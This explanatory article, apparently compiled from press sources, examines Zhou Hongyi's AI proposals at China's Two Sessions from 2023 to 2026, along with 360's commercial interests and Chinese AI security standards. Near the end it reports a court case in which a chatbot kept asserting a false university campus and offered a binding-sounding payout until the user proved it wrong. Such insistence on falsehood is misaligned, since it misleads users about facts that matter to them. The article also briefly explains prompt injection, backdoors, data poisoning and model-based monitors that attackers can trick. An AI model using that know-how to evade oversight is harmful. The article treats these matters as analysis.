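# Zhou Hongyi's proposals on artificial intelligence at China's Two Sessions, 2023 to 2026

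## Zhou Hongyi, 360 and how a CPPCC proposal works

Zhou Hongyi is a Chinese internet entrepreneur who founded and chairs the cybersecurity company 360 (also called Qihoo 360 or 360 Security Technology). Since 2018 he has sat on the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the country's top political advisory body. The committee meets every March alongside the legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), and the two meetings together are called the Two Sessions. There, committee members submit proposals (*ti'an*), formal written suggestions on public policy.

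In his proposals since 2023, Zhou has asked for artificial intelligence policies covering research partnerships, open-source projects, adoption by government and business, the security of AI systems, and computing power. His company, 360, sells AI and security products to government and business, so it is worth asking what 360 stood to gain from each proposal, as well as whether anyone in government acted on it.

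### An adviser who began with cybersecurity

Zhou's first proposals, in 2018, all concerned cybersecurity, according to China Daily's *Voices of tech entrepreneurs from the two sessions* (2018). They included proposals on managing software vulnerabilities, training security staff and reporting cyberattacks. China Daily's *Political adviser's cyber security proposal* (2018) describes the one on reporting. Zhou argued that China's cybersecurity law had made governments and companies more willing to report attacks, but that some still hid them to escape liability. He wanted detailed regulations, clear reporting procedures and heavier punishment for concealment. He also wanted the state to encourage governments and businesses to use professional cybersecurity services, which 360 provides.

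In 2019 he proposed that telecom carriers, research institutes, state-owned enterprises and private security firms jointly build a "cyber security brain" for mutual defence, according to China Daily's *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions* (2019). In 2022 he called for a national emergency response system for digital security. He also proposed requiring every smart car to undergo a "collision test in digital space" before going on sale in China, according to China Daily's *Zhou Hongyi, CPPCC member, founder and chairman of 360 Security Group*. The journalist Peng (2023), in *AI大模型技术攻关需产研协同创新*, wrote that Zhou's proposals in his first five years had mostly followed industry talking points and network security. His proposals did not cover large models, the usual Chinese term for large AI systems such as the one behind ChatGPT, until 2023.

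### What 360 sells

Most people in China know 360 for its free antivirus tools, browser and search engine. The company earns money from their traffic, mainly through advertising. 360 Security Technology's *2024年年度报告*, its annual report for 2024, put the monthly users of its PC browser and navigation pages at more than 400 million. Security for paying institutions brings in less revenue, according to *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), the summary of the company's latest annual report.

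| Line of business | 2024, RMB billion | 2025, RMB billion | Share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet advertising and services | 4.166 | 4.394 | 50.5% |
| Internet value-added services (memberships, games) | 1.379 | 1.950 | 22.4% |
| Security and other | 1.287 | 1.446 | 16.6% |
| Smart hardware (cameras, doorbells, dashcams) | 1.014 | 0.798 | 9.2% |
| Total, with a small remainder | 7.948 | 8.693 | 100% |

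The accounts have no line for AI. 360 launched its own large model, 360 Zhinao, in March 2023 and has since built AI into nearly everything it sells, from advertising tools to office software and cameras, so nobody outside the company can work out what AI earns it. Part of that business goes to institutions. By its own count 360 had trained and delivered models for customers in nearly 20 industries by the time of the 2024 report. It had also tested or installed a separate model for security work at more than 50 large customers in fields such as government, energy and finance. Newer products include a guard for other companies' large models and a "swarm" of security agents. (An AI agent is a system built on a large model that uses tools and carries out tasks of several steps.)

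Government is both a customer and a partner of 360. The company has built public security platforms with the authorities of more than 20 cities, and it joined the national computer virus response centre in investigating a foreign cyberattack on Northwestern Polytechnical University. In the 2025 summary, it cites estimates by the market researcher IDC that government bodies were the largest buyers of cybersecurity in China in 2024, with 25.4% of spending. The company also tells investors there that it operates in a favourable policy environment. It quotes the 2026 Government Work Report, the premier's annual policy statement, on AI Plus, the state programme for spreading AI through industry and public services.

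A policy that pushed public bodies to buy AI, or protection for it, would therefore increase demand in a market where 360 already competes. 360's revenue from this market is so far modest next to its advertising revenue, so the attraction is future growth. Security revenue fell 27% in 2024, partly because customers signed off fewer projects, and a 12% recovery in 2025 left it well below its 2023 level. The company as a whole made a net profit of only RMB 263 million in 2025, after losing RMB 1.09 billion in 2024.

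Zhou controls a little over half of the votes in 360. He owns 5.35% of the shares directly, and the controlling shareholder, a holding company now in liquidation, has entrusted him with the voting rights to its 47.10%.

### The CPPCC and the legislature

Press accounts sometimes confuse the two March meetings and describe Zhou as a lawmaker. He is a member of the CPPCC, which advises, and has no vote on any law. People's Daily (2026) gives 2,125 as the number of CPPCC members due to attend that year's session. NPC deputies, by contrast, belong to the organs of state power and help to exercise that power. Li (2025), a vice-chairman of the NPC's standing committee, described them this way in *关于《中华人民共和国全国人民代表大会和地方各级人民代表大会代表法（修正草案）》的说明*, when presenting an amendment to the law on deputies. The NPC had 2,878 deputies in March 2026, according to China Information News (2026).

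The agendas for March 2024, reprinted in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *2024年全国“两会”精神专题学习资料汇编* (2024), show the difference. The legislature examined the Government Work Report, the budget and a revision of the law on the organisation of the State Council, China's cabinet. The CPPCC considered reports on its own work, and its members sat in on the legislature's meeting to hear and discuss the Government Work Report.

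The confusion is understandable, because ministries handle the written requests of both bodies together. NPC deputies file "suggestions" and CPPCC members file "proposals". At a briefing by the State Council Information Office (2018), officials said that State Council departments had led the handling of 7,471 suggestions and 3,665 proposals (87% of all CPPCC proposals) in 2017. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, a natural recipient for many of Zhou's requests, led the handling of 350 suggestions and proposals combined.

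### From submission to reply

CPPCC members can submit proposals alone or jointly, as can the political parties and organisations that take part in the CPPCC. The CPPCC Guizhou Provincial Committee's *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024), a provincial rulebook modelled on the national one, defines a proposal as a written opinion or suggestion that goes to a proposals committee for review. If the committee registers the proposal, it goes to a "handling unit", usually a government department, which must deal with it and reply in writing.

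Screening removes or redirects a fair number of proposals. By the evening of 5 March, the committee had received 5,865 proposals for the 2026 session. It registered 5,005, merged 451 into others and downgraded 409 to "opinions and suggestions", according to its own report, *中国人民政治协商会议第十四届全国委员会提案委员会关于政协十四届四次会议提案审查情况的报告* (People's Daily, 2026). Proposals are assigned after the session. In 2026 the meeting on handling the year's proposals took place on 30 March (CPPCC National Committee, 2026). Members can also submit proposals outside the session, throughout the year.

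For 2025, the latest full year, the CPPCC received 5,992 proposals and registered 5,061, of which individual members wrote 4,578. The handling units had answered 99.9% of the registered proposals by March 2026, and CGTN's *CPPCC handled 99.9% of 5,061 registered proposals in 2025* (2026) reported this figure in English as a "handling rate".

That figure counts replies, and a department can meet its obligation by explaining why it will not do what the member asks. The tracking form in Shenzhen Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *深圳市政协2021年提案工作清单表* (2021), for example, has columns for what the bureau finished that year, what it left for the next, and why a suggestion could not be adopted.

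Even a favourable reply may promise little. In 2025, a business federation in Shanghai's Pudong district proposed that the district speed up the development of large models. The reply, Pudong New Area Science, Technology and Economy Commission's *对浦东新区政协七届四次会议第049号提案的答复* (2025), is labelled "resolved or adopted". But the measures it lists include a computing centre already under construction and a project linking computing to power supply that a national agency had approved in 2024, so the reply partly described what officials were already doing. Likewise, a ministry's reply to a national proposal records a position but does not by itself create a rule or a budget. CPPCC leaders stress that proposals are consultative and advisory.

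The CPPCC picked 76 key proposals in 2025 and supervised their handling. Each year it also names about 2% of registered proposals as outstanding, based on their quality and the recommendations of the departments that handled them. It chose 100 for 2025, including 68 from individual members, or roughly one in 67 of the registered proposals written by individuals (CPPCC National Committee, 2026). One of Zhou's proposals, on data security, has won this commendation, but a proposal can win it without leading to any change in policy.

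The leadership's annual account of proposal work gives a sense of how officials judge the influence of proposals. According to the account for 2025, proposals on school bullying were incorporated into revised legislation, and proposals on the carbon market were reflected in a named policy document. Proposals on AI get weaker credit, as an "important reference" for fostering new industries, with no member or policy named.

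### What a seat is worth to a company

Research suggests that business people can benefit from a seat in a Chinese representative body even when policy does not change. In *The Returns to Office in a "Rubber Stamp" Parliament* (2014), the political scientist Rory Truex compared companies whose chief executives sat in the NPC with similar companies whose executives did not. A seat added about 1.5 percentage points to a company's returns and 3 to 4 points to its operating profit margin in a given year. Truex attributed the gain mainly to reputation, because outsiders saw the seat as a sign of good standing, and much less to influence over policy. In *The Private Sector in Public Office* (2019), Yue Hou finds that entrepreneurs in local congresses use their seats to protect their firms from officials who might prey on them.

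Both works study congresses, so they apply to an advisory body only by analogy, but they suggest that a proposal can bring benefits other than its adoption. Each March, Zhou's proposals bring him national press coverage as an adviser on AI, and 360 may benefit from that coverage whether or not a ministry adopts any of them.

### What the record leaves out

The full texts of Zhou's AI proposals do not appear to be public, nor does any ministry reply that can be matched to one. Such documents can be published, as when the CPPCC printed excerpts from more than 2,000 proposals in 2025 and Pudong put its reply online. The record of Zhou's proposals consists mainly of interviews and summaries that 360 circulates. *《中国日报》等刊发全国政协委员周鸿祎两会采访*, a post on 360's forum, gathers his interviews from the 2024 session, including one with China Daily about what he "will propose" on AI security.

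Interviews of this kind often take place before the committee screens proposals, and they don't show whether it registered a proposal, merged it or turned it into an opinion, or which ministry received it. They also mix the request with promotion of 360's business. Talking to Peng in 2023, Zhou set out a plan for city security centres and also described the centres 360 had already built. Where only an interview survives, the exact wording of the request is uncertain, and a remark to a reporter may never have been part of a proposal.

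### Three tests of uptake

Because the records are so thin, a later policy that resembles one of Zhou's proposals is weak evidence that he influenced it. Showing uptake requires a traceable official response: a reply, a commendation, or a policy document that credits the proposal. These responses show different things, since a reply shows that officials read the proposal, but they adopted it only if they acted because of it.

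The order of events can count against a claim even where such a response exists. A policy that officials had announced or drafted before the session did not result from a proposal made there, and the CPPCC encourages its members to follow policy. It publishes suggested topics and holds briefings to help them choose subjects that match the government's concerns. Zhou has been open about working this way. In March 2019 he told reporters that he had been studying that year's Government Work Report and that it already contained the answer to their question about digital technology and traditional industry, as China Electronics News (2019) reported. An adviser's proposal may therefore match government policy because the adviser was following that policy.

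It also matters whether other people were asking for the same thing. Zhou is not the only security executive in the CPPCC. In March 2023, on the same newspaper page as Zhou, Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the rival firm Qi-Anxin, warned that ChatGPT would make hackers more productive and said his company was training its own security model. In 2025 Qi called for stronger safeguards as companies adopted AI (Ouyang 2025, *AI advance prompting security safeguards*). That same month Xiao Xinguang, founder of the security firm Antiy, made a similar case about the risks and defensive uses of large models (Zhang 2025, *用好大模型这把“双刃剑”*). The journalist Fu counted nearly ten NPC deputies and CPPCC members with suggestions on AI fakes and fraud at that session. If a rule on AI security follows such a session, Zhou is one of several people who could take credit for it.

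## 2023 and 2024: research partnerships, open source, industry models and security standards

Zhou first put large models into a proposal in March 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He told Peng that AI would bring an industrial revolution, and that China should study how the Americans had organised their breakthrough as well as the technology. He proposed that large technology companies team up with key research institutes to form a Chinese "Microsoft + OpenAI", which would lead the country's work on large models. He also asked the state to support several long-term, national-level open-source projects for large models, whose code and models outsiders could use and build on. His other proposals that year concerned digital security centres for cities and online software services for small firms.

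### A Chinese "Microsoft + OpenAI"

Zhou attributed ChatGPT's success to OpenAI's concentration on research, models and combining algorithms, and to Microsoft's engineering, industrial strength and focus on products. He said ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months because it worked well, met a real need and was easy for anyone to use. He concluded that research from Chinese universities and institutes had to go through engineering, product design and sale, and that users' feedback would then improve the model.

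This explanation leaves out funding. Microsoft had invested more than $3 billion in OpenAI by 2022 and planned to add $10 billion, according to a Chinese report translated in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'*. Zhou did not specify an amount or a funder when he described his request to Peng.

With its search engine, browser and large user base, 360 was a natural candidate for Microsoft's role in such a partnership, but its own model was still weak. On 29 March 2023 Zhou showed a prototype chatbot at a security conference and stressed that it was not yet a product. Yicai Global (2023) reported that it often gave wrong answers and undercounted Lionel Messi's goals for Argentina by two. 360's shares still rose by the 10% daily limit at one point the next day and closed up 2.4%.

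On 16 May, 360 and the model developer Zhipu AI announced that they had jointly built a model called 360GLM. In the announcement, which the brokerage uSMART reposted as *360與智譜AI宣佈戰略合作*, the companies repeated the wording of Zhou's proposal almost exactly, and Zhou said the deal drew on Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, expected 360 to help with training data, engineering, finding uses for the model and selling it.

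Within about ten weeks of the session, 360 and Zhipu had arranged a version of Zhou's proposal. It was looser than the arrangement he admired. Zhou had asked for partnerships with research institutes, but Zhipu is a company, and the announcement mentions no investment by 360, which also kept developing its own model, 360GPT, alongside the joint one. Zhipu raised $558 million by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*.

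### Open-source projects

National open-source projects would also have suited 360, because a company that isn't at the front of research can save a lot of work by building on models that others publish. Zhou made a similar point about China as a whole in 2024, saying that Chinese companies catch up fast once the direction is clear, especially if others release open-source projects.

360 has since built on other developers' open models. In May 2024 it released a version of Llama 3, an open model from the American company Meta, that could take in much longer texts, according to Qihoo 360's *360Zhinao3* (2025). Its Nano AI assistant runs R1, the open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek whose release Zhou praised in 2025, and offers more than 50 models from 16 Chinese developers, according to Huanqiu's *360与华为合作 为纳米AI提供高性能算力保障*. 360 has also published several small models of its own, and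 companies can use the April 2025 versions commercially for free.

### What others asked for in 2023

Zhou was one of several people at the 2023 session who wanted the state to organise a response to ChatGPT. Zhu Songchun, a CPPCC member who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, wanted China to treat artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) as it had once treated "Two Bombs, One Satellite", its Cold War programme for nuclear weapons and a satellite. He called for research, industry and investment funds under domestic control, and compared the technology's influence to that of the atomic bomb.

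Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, made proposals much closer to Zhou's request. His suggestions as an NPC deputy covered seven areas, according to China Electronics News (2023). He wanted leading companies to form long-term research alliances with national laboratories and state key laboratories, within a special national project. He also wanted the state to pay for public computing centres, build a national data platform and support Chinese chips and software for large models. Liu also cited OpenAI and Microsoft, but focused on their investment agreement, which he thought gave founders and key engineers more freedom to pursue a long-term goal.

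Liu's plan was more detailed than Zhou's, including about who would supply the computing power and data. A third participant, CPPCC member Kou Gang, asked for joint innovation among universities, institutes and companies, according to ChinaTalk. Of the requests ChinaTalk collected, only Zhou's included national open-source projects.

In spring 2023, the city of Beijing drafted an AI plan for 2023 to 2025 that would coordinate universities, research institutes and leading technology companies. The plan resembles Liu's and Kou's requests as much as Zhou's, and no public record connects it to any of them.

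### Digital security as public infrastructure

Zhou made three proposals in 2024. China Daily's *Biz leaders offer thoughts on China's future at two sessions* (2024) lists them as public infrastructure for digital security, large models for particular industries, and the security of general-purpose large models.

The infrastructure proposal continued a campaign that Zhou had begun before ChatGPT's release. In 2022 he asked the government to include digital security in "new infrastructure", the official term for digital-age public works, according to China Daily's *Two sessions* (2022). A year later he told Peng that many organisations bought security hardware and software but could not afford to operate them properly. He proposed pooling data, experts, analysis and technical capabilities in city-level centres. Provinces, cities, counties and industrial parks would include these centres in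 their development plans.

The problem is real, and sharing staff and equipment is a reasonable response. But 360 was also selling the solution, and no other request from these two years would have helped its security business so directly. Zhou told Peng that building such centres would enlarge the digital security market.

### Smaller models for particular industries

In his industry-model proposal, Zhou argued that some specialised fields did not need models with over 100 billion parameters and that a little over 10 billion would do, as Lv (2024) reported in *Xiaomi's Lei Jun, Other Tech Bosses Submit AI Proposals*. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with more of them generally costs more to train and run. Zhou said companies should build the smaller models into their business processes and products.

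He gave several reasons for this. In June 2023 he said that public models lacked knowledge of particular industries, put data at risk, produced unreliable content and cost too much to control easily, according to China Daily (2023). In interviews around the 2024 session, which 360 collected on its forum, he added that China had the world's most complete range of industries and therefore more places to apply the technology than any other country. That November he told China Securities Journal that China faced limits on chips and data, and that a developer could avoid competing for both by taking a general model with 10 billion parameters, or even a few billion, and training it further on data from one field.

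The argument is strongest for narrow, repetitive work where an organisation has good data of its own and can check the results. It is weaker for tasks that need broad knowledge or long reasoning, because a small model may lack abilities that extra training in one field cannot supply. Zhou's plan also depended on someone continuing to build good general models that it could start from. He accepted this, and told China Youth Daily that Chinese companies should keep chasing the leaders in general models too.

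This was also 360's sales strategy. In July 2023 Zhou told a Beijing conference that the real opportunity for large models lay in the enterprise market (Gao, 2023, *Founder of Chinese internet security company 360 sees real opportunity*). By November 2024 he was describing 360's own models for government offices, police work and factories. But he advised government bodies and companies to be careful and treat the technology as a "co-pilot" (Shen, *large language models should be 'kept in a cage' during initial adoption*).

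### Standards and evaluations

Zhou's third proposal in 2024 was that China should draft security standards for large models and evaluate the models, so that people could not misuse or exploit them. In *Biz leaders*, he divided the risks into technical, content and human ones, while China Daily's *CPPCC member urges focus on AI security* (2024) lists the last category as ethics. He did not define the categories there, but in the November interview he mentioned software vulnerabilities and malicious code, which belong under technical risk, and fraud with cloned voices and faces, which is closer to content risk. In March he had also warned that deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video) could be used as a weapon against a country's political system.

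Zhou wanted government departments to encourage companies to strengthen their abilities in both security and AI. His company, 360, already sold both, so this would have favoured it over companies with only one. Mandatory evaluations could also create work for security firms.

Qi Xiangdong of Qi-Anxin raised many of the same dangers that March, including deepfake fraud, leaked data and easier hacking. According to China Electronics News (2024), he wanted the state to support "AI + security" products as it had supported electric cars. Leading companies in each industry would develop the products jointly with security firms. A special fund would back developers with grants, subsidised loans or research projects, and customers would receive subsidies for using the products. Qi was mostly asking for help in using AI to defend networks, while Zhou also wanted rules for the AI models themselves.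 Either policy would have increased demand for their companies' products.

### The GPT-4 forecast

At the same session Zhou predicted that China could close the gap with OpenAI's GPT-4 within one to two years, between March 2025 and March 2026. His March 2023 estimate that Chinese models were two to three years behind GPT-4 implied the same dates, but he had not held this view consistently. When 360 launched a new version of its model in June 2023, he said he wanted to take back an earlier claim of a two-year gap, as the journalist Li reported in *360 releases Smart Brain*. He also said at the launch that Chinese models already matched the older GPT-3.5 and were chasing GPT-4 "at a rate beyond imagination", according to Lv (2023) in *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0*.

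Zhou's 2024 forecast of when China would match GPT-4, a model from March 2023, turned out well. By July 2025 Zhipu, 360's partner, had released GLM-4.5. 刘 and 胡 reported in *智谱GLM-4.5,这款国产旗舰大模型开源成全球焦点* that Zhipu ranked the model third in the world on its average over 12 benchmarks, behind two foreign models. Zhipu chose the benchmarks, but it was comparing GLM-4.5 with much newer systems than GPT-4. The leading American models had also improved since Zhou's forecast, so matching GPT-4 did not mean catching up with them.

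### AI Plus

The government announced a policy close to Zhou's industry-model proposal almost as soon as he made it. Global Times' *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024) reported that the premier, in the Government Work Report on 5 March 2024, promised more research on big data and AI, wider use of both, and an "AI Plus" initiative. The CPPCC session had opened only the day before. Officials must have drafted the report before they could process any proposals from that session, so Zhou's proposal cannot have produced AI Plus.

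Zhou had been promoting industry models in speeches since the previous June, and officials may have heard him, but others had also been arguing for wider use of AI. At the 2024 session Yang Jie, chairman of the state-owned carrier China Mobile, called for a move from "+AI" to "AI+", by which he meant treating AI as basic infrastructure for the economy rather than as an aid. Lv reported Yang's request alongside Zhou's.

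The State Council set detailed targets for AI Plus in August 2025, in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The document aims for more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. It also provides for national bases where developers can test AI applications, and for government funding and procurement to support AI, which could bring business to 360. The adoption targets do not mention the small specialised models that Zhou had recommended.

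The section on open source comes closer to what Zhou asked for in 2023. The State Council promises to support open-source communities, cultivate "high-quality open-source projects" and develop some with international influence. Universities may count open-source contributions towards students' credits and staff achievements. Zhou had wanted several national projects with long-term support, whereas the State Council describes a wider system of communities and incentives and does not commit to such projects. Elsewhere it calls for closer coordination between research, engineering and product launches, which recalls his argument about Microsoft and OpenAI, but it does not create a flagship partnership like theirs.

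Zhou's proposal could have influenced the opinions, since they came nearly two and a half years later. But much else had happened in between, including the worldwide attention that DeepSeek's open model attracted in early 2025. The open-source section credits no adviser, and no published reply links it to Zhou. The evidence shows only that the policy is broadly in line with his request.

### Security rules that came before the proposal

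In March 2024, Zhou called for AI security standards and evaluations. By then, China already had both for generative AI services open to the public.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2023 | Seven agencies issue the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which take effect in August |
| October 2023 | TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, publishes draft security requirements for comment |
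| 29 February 2024 | Date on TC260's final requirements |
| 4 March 2024 | TC260 formally unveils them; the CPPCC session opens |
| 5 March 2024 | China Daily reports Zhou's proposal |
| 17 May 2024 | Draft national standard, based on the February requirements |
| 25 April 2025 | Final national standard |
| 1 November 2025 | The standard takes effect |

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains that the committee's requirements gave companies a standard for carrying out the security assessment already provided for in Article 17 of the Interim Measures. The October draft had already set out 31 security risks and a limit on harmful training data, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*.

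The final version, TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), requires a provider to test its model with at least 1,000 questions from a test bank that covers all 31 risks. These risks range from political subversion and discrimination to copyright infringement and seriously inaccurate medical information, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of them. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The provider can run the assessment itself or hire an outside evaluator, and it submits the report when it registers the service with the authorities.

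Zhou may have wanted something broader than the TC260 requirements. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not clearly cover the models he was recommending to industry, which a company uses only internally. They also focus on content. Providers must guard against malicious inputs and look for software vulnerabilities, but most of the numerical tests concern a model's training data and output.

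The later national standard paid more attention to attacks on the models. In May 2024 the market regulator and the national standards administration published a draft, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), that added backdoor attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks to the threats that providers must monitor. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and an adversarial attack uses inputs designed to fool it. The final version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), requires regular checks for backdoors. These additions came after Zhou's proposal and fit his category of technical risk. But the drafters were extending their own February document, and Qi had also warned about attacks on AI systems at the March 2024 session, so the timing alone is weak evidence of Zhou's influence.

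360 could influence the standard more directly through the standards committee, where a company can take part whether or not its founder sits in the CPPCC. Zhipu, iFlytek and the security firm Topsec helped draft the February 2024 requirements, but two other security firms, 360 and Qi-Anxin, did not. The drafters of the final 2025 version included Beijing Qihoo Technology, a 360 company, along with iFlytek, Topsec and DeepSeek.

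## 2025: tolerance for hallucinations and AI used to secure AI

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reasons through a problem before answering. By March, organisations in Chinese education, healthcare and justice were using it, according to China Daily's *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (2025). Zhou's AI proposals that year addressed the problems of this rapid adoption. He asked regulators to tolerate some hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that large models produce. He also asked the state to support companies that use AI to protect AI systems.

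### DeepSeek and open source

Zhou said at the session that "open-source will triumph over closed-source systems", according to Pakistan Today's *DeepSeek, AI model a transformative approach to global innovation*. He argued that when a developer publishes its model, companies build products on it, and engineers, professors and doctoral students around the world help improve it. The developer may earn little directly from the model but benefits from this outside work. Countries without much money or expertise can also build on an open model.

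Baidu, Tencent and China's three telecom operators had adopted open models by then, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had begun to do so. That shows how quickly an open model can spread, but not that it will outperform closed ones, which Microsoft and Amazon also sell. DeepSeek was also only partly open. It published R1's parameters but not its training data, so outsiders could run and adapt the model but not rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 standard for AI requires complete code, public parameters and transparency about training data, according to *开源大模型DeepSeek实现三个“首次”* (2025), a briefing on the Chinese commerce ministry's website.

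In his China Daily article *2025 a crucial year for AI applications* (2025), Zhou wrote that DeepSeek had dispelled concerns about China's limited supply of chips. But Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist and fellow CPPCC member, thought DeepSeek's efficiency had also exposed China's shortage of high-end computing.

Zhou made open source one of his proposals in 2023 but does not seem to have done so in 2025. The summary of his 2025 proposals that China Daily prepared for the CPPCC's website covers the safety of large models and hallucinations, while he argued for open source in interviews and his article. This was also a safe position to take, since Lou Qinjian, the spokesman for the NPC session, had publicly praised DeepSeek's open approach on 4 March.

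### The case for tolerating hallucinations

Zhou explained the hallucination proposal to Ma, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *四位全国政协委员畅谈2025科技新趋势*. He said that hallucination is inherent to large models and that nobody can eliminate it. He also tied it to creativity, because the same ability to connect seemingly unrelated ideas makes a model seem clever and leads it to make things up. In Global Times' *'Using AI to secure AI' in large language model applications* (2025), he gave the example of imagining new drug molecules or protein structures.

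The drug example works because scientists test a molecule before anyone takes it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a fact usually runs no such test and gains nothing from an invented answer. Developers also seem able to reduce hallucinations without making a model less capable. *AI大語言模型幻覺控制能力深度評測報告* (2025), from the University of Hong Kong's business school, compared 37 Chinese and American models working in Chinese. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 controlled hallucinations best, followed by Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus series, and these were also among the most capable models of the time. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro did best among the Chinese models but scored well below them. All of these models were closed, so open source had not yet led on this measure. The report did not measure creativity, so some trade-off may exist, but Zhou's claim that a model without hallucinations would not be intelligent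 looks too strong.

Zhou accepted that companies could reduce hallucinations, and recommended retrieval-augmented generation. This method searches a trusted collection, such as a professional database or current web pages, and gives the model the relevant passages. It helps most when the answer already exists in writing. It can still fail if the collection is out of date, the search finds the wrong passage or the model uses the right one incorrectly.

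Zhou wanted "flexible" regulation because some errors would remain. If a hallucination caused an ordinary mistake, he wanted regulators to let the company correct itself rather than immediately shut down the service or withdraw it from the market. He thought this would encourage more companies to attempt what DeepSeek had done. The published accounts do not define an ordinary mistake or give a deadline for correcting one. They also name no service that regulators had closed over a hallucination, so it is unclear how serious a threat he was responding to.

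Zhou said in the interview that hallucinations were a very serious problem in medicine, law and finance, where accuracy matters most. The summary on the CPPCC's website omits this remark, so the proposal itself may not have contained an exception for these fields. Without one, the leniency would extend to healthcare and justice, where organisations had already adopted R1.

The proposal would have helped 360 along with every other chatbot company. Because 360's Nano AI assistant could also hallucinate, the company faced the same regulatory risk.

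### The safe-harbour analogy

Zhou modelled his request on the "safe harbour" rule in internet law. Under this rule, a platform is generally not liable for a user's unlawful post if the platform did not know about it and removes it promptly after a complaint. China's Civil Code contains a version of the rule, so forums and video sites do not have to check every post in advance.

Under Chinese law, a worker who loses a labour arbitration case has 15 days to take it to court. If someone on a legal forum tells her that she has 30, the forum has a good claim to safe harbour because it did not write the post, it can delete the post after a complaint, and the worker can still try to hold the author responsible.

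If a chatbot tells her 30 days, the company's own system wrote the answer, so a rule that protects hosts of other people's content does not fit. Deleting the answer would achieve little, because she has already read it and the model may repeat the mistake to someone else in different words. The company has to fix the cause, perhaps by making the system retrieve the current text of the law.

Zhou appears to have asked only for the chance to correct a problem after a complaint, as safe harbour allows. In the published accounts, he does not seek immunity from lawsuits. Correcting the system would protect future users but would not help the worker who has missed her deadline.

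In February 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court also declined to treat an AI company as a passive host, ruling against a platform whose users had generated images of Ultraman, a fictional character. According to Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*, the court expected the operator to know more about what users were generating and to take steps against infringement because it had adapted an open model for particular uses and profited from the results.

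### The Hangzhou ruling on hallucination

The same court later decided what Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, describe as China's first case about AI hallucination. In June 2025, a user named Liang asked an AI app about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, the app's replies repeated that the campus existed and offered him RMB 100,000 if that was wrong. The replies acknowledged the error only after he supplied the university's admissions information, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for RMB 9,999. The court dismissed his claim, and neither side appealed. Sixth Tone dates the ruling to December 2025, and Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026.

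The court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise, and that the company had not agreed to be bound by what its app generated. It also classed generative AI as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove that the company was at fault, which product liability would not have required. The judges reasoned that providers cannot fully foresee or control what their models generate, and that stricter liability could hold back the industry.

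They also said that a careful provider must keep out content that the law prohibits, warn users clearly that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. When major interests are at stake, the provider must give a specific warning at that time. The company had displayed warnings and used retrieval-augmented generation, so the court found no fault. Liang had not proved any loss either.

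The ruling resembles the tolerance Zhou wanted, and the court credited the company for using the remedy he had recommended. But the judges applied the Civil Code's general fault rule to a claim for damages, whereas Zhou had asked regulators for leniency. Song and Wu mention no CPPCC proposal in their account of the reasoning. The ruling might not protect the chatbot company in the example above, because a court could decide that a legal deadline called for a specific warning.

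A chatbot's false statements about people can harm someone who has never used it or seen its warnings. Zhu (2026), in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, finds China's rules on such statements confused and recommends presuming fault when a provider, acting as a processor of personal information, infringes someone's rights. A Hamburg court held Grok's operator liable after the chatbot falsely stated on X that an association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).

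### Three layers of security

Zhou's security proposal concerned organisations that connect a large model to their own documents and systems. He argued that a weakness in the base model, the knowledge base or an agent could endanger the whole operation, and that traditional security products could not deal with problems such as hallucination.

The base model is the general model the organisation builds on. Zhou's example of harm was false output that misleads people making policy, interpreting a law or making business decisions. In his China Daily article, he added prompt injection, in which an attacker writes an input that makes the system reveal information or do something its owner did not intend.

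A knowledge base holds internal documents that a model can search. Zhou described a company that loads important files into one, after which anyone who asks the model can get whatever it finds there. Ordinary access controls can prevent much of this if the system checks who is asking before it retrieves a document. They protect less if the company has also trained the model on the files, because the model may then reproduce their contents without retrieving anything.

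Agents connect the model to email, IT and industrial control systems. Zhou warned that an attack on an agent could cause anything from harmful emails to a halted production line. At a forum in Tianjin that May, he said a hallucination could cause the same kinds of damage without any attack, according to 环球网's *2025上合组织论坛* (2025). This makes his request for tolerance harder to apply, since an error that is harmless in a chatbot's answer could stop a factory if an agent acts on it.

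The three layers cover a system already in use. Global Times pointed out that attackers can also interfere earlier, for example by poisoning the model's training data.

Zhou's solution was *yi mo zhi mo*, or "using models to govern models". A model trained for security work would control access to the knowledge base, supervise which tools an agent calls, and catch false or manipulated output from the base model. This could help because people cannot check everything a busy system does. But the security model is itself a large model, so it can make mistakes and attackers can try to trick it. It is therefore better used alongside fixed permissions and human approval of risky actions than in place of them. Ziniu News (2026) reported that Zhou was still promoting the idea in September 2026, by then using 360's security agents as the example.

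### Support for lead firms and an industry alliance

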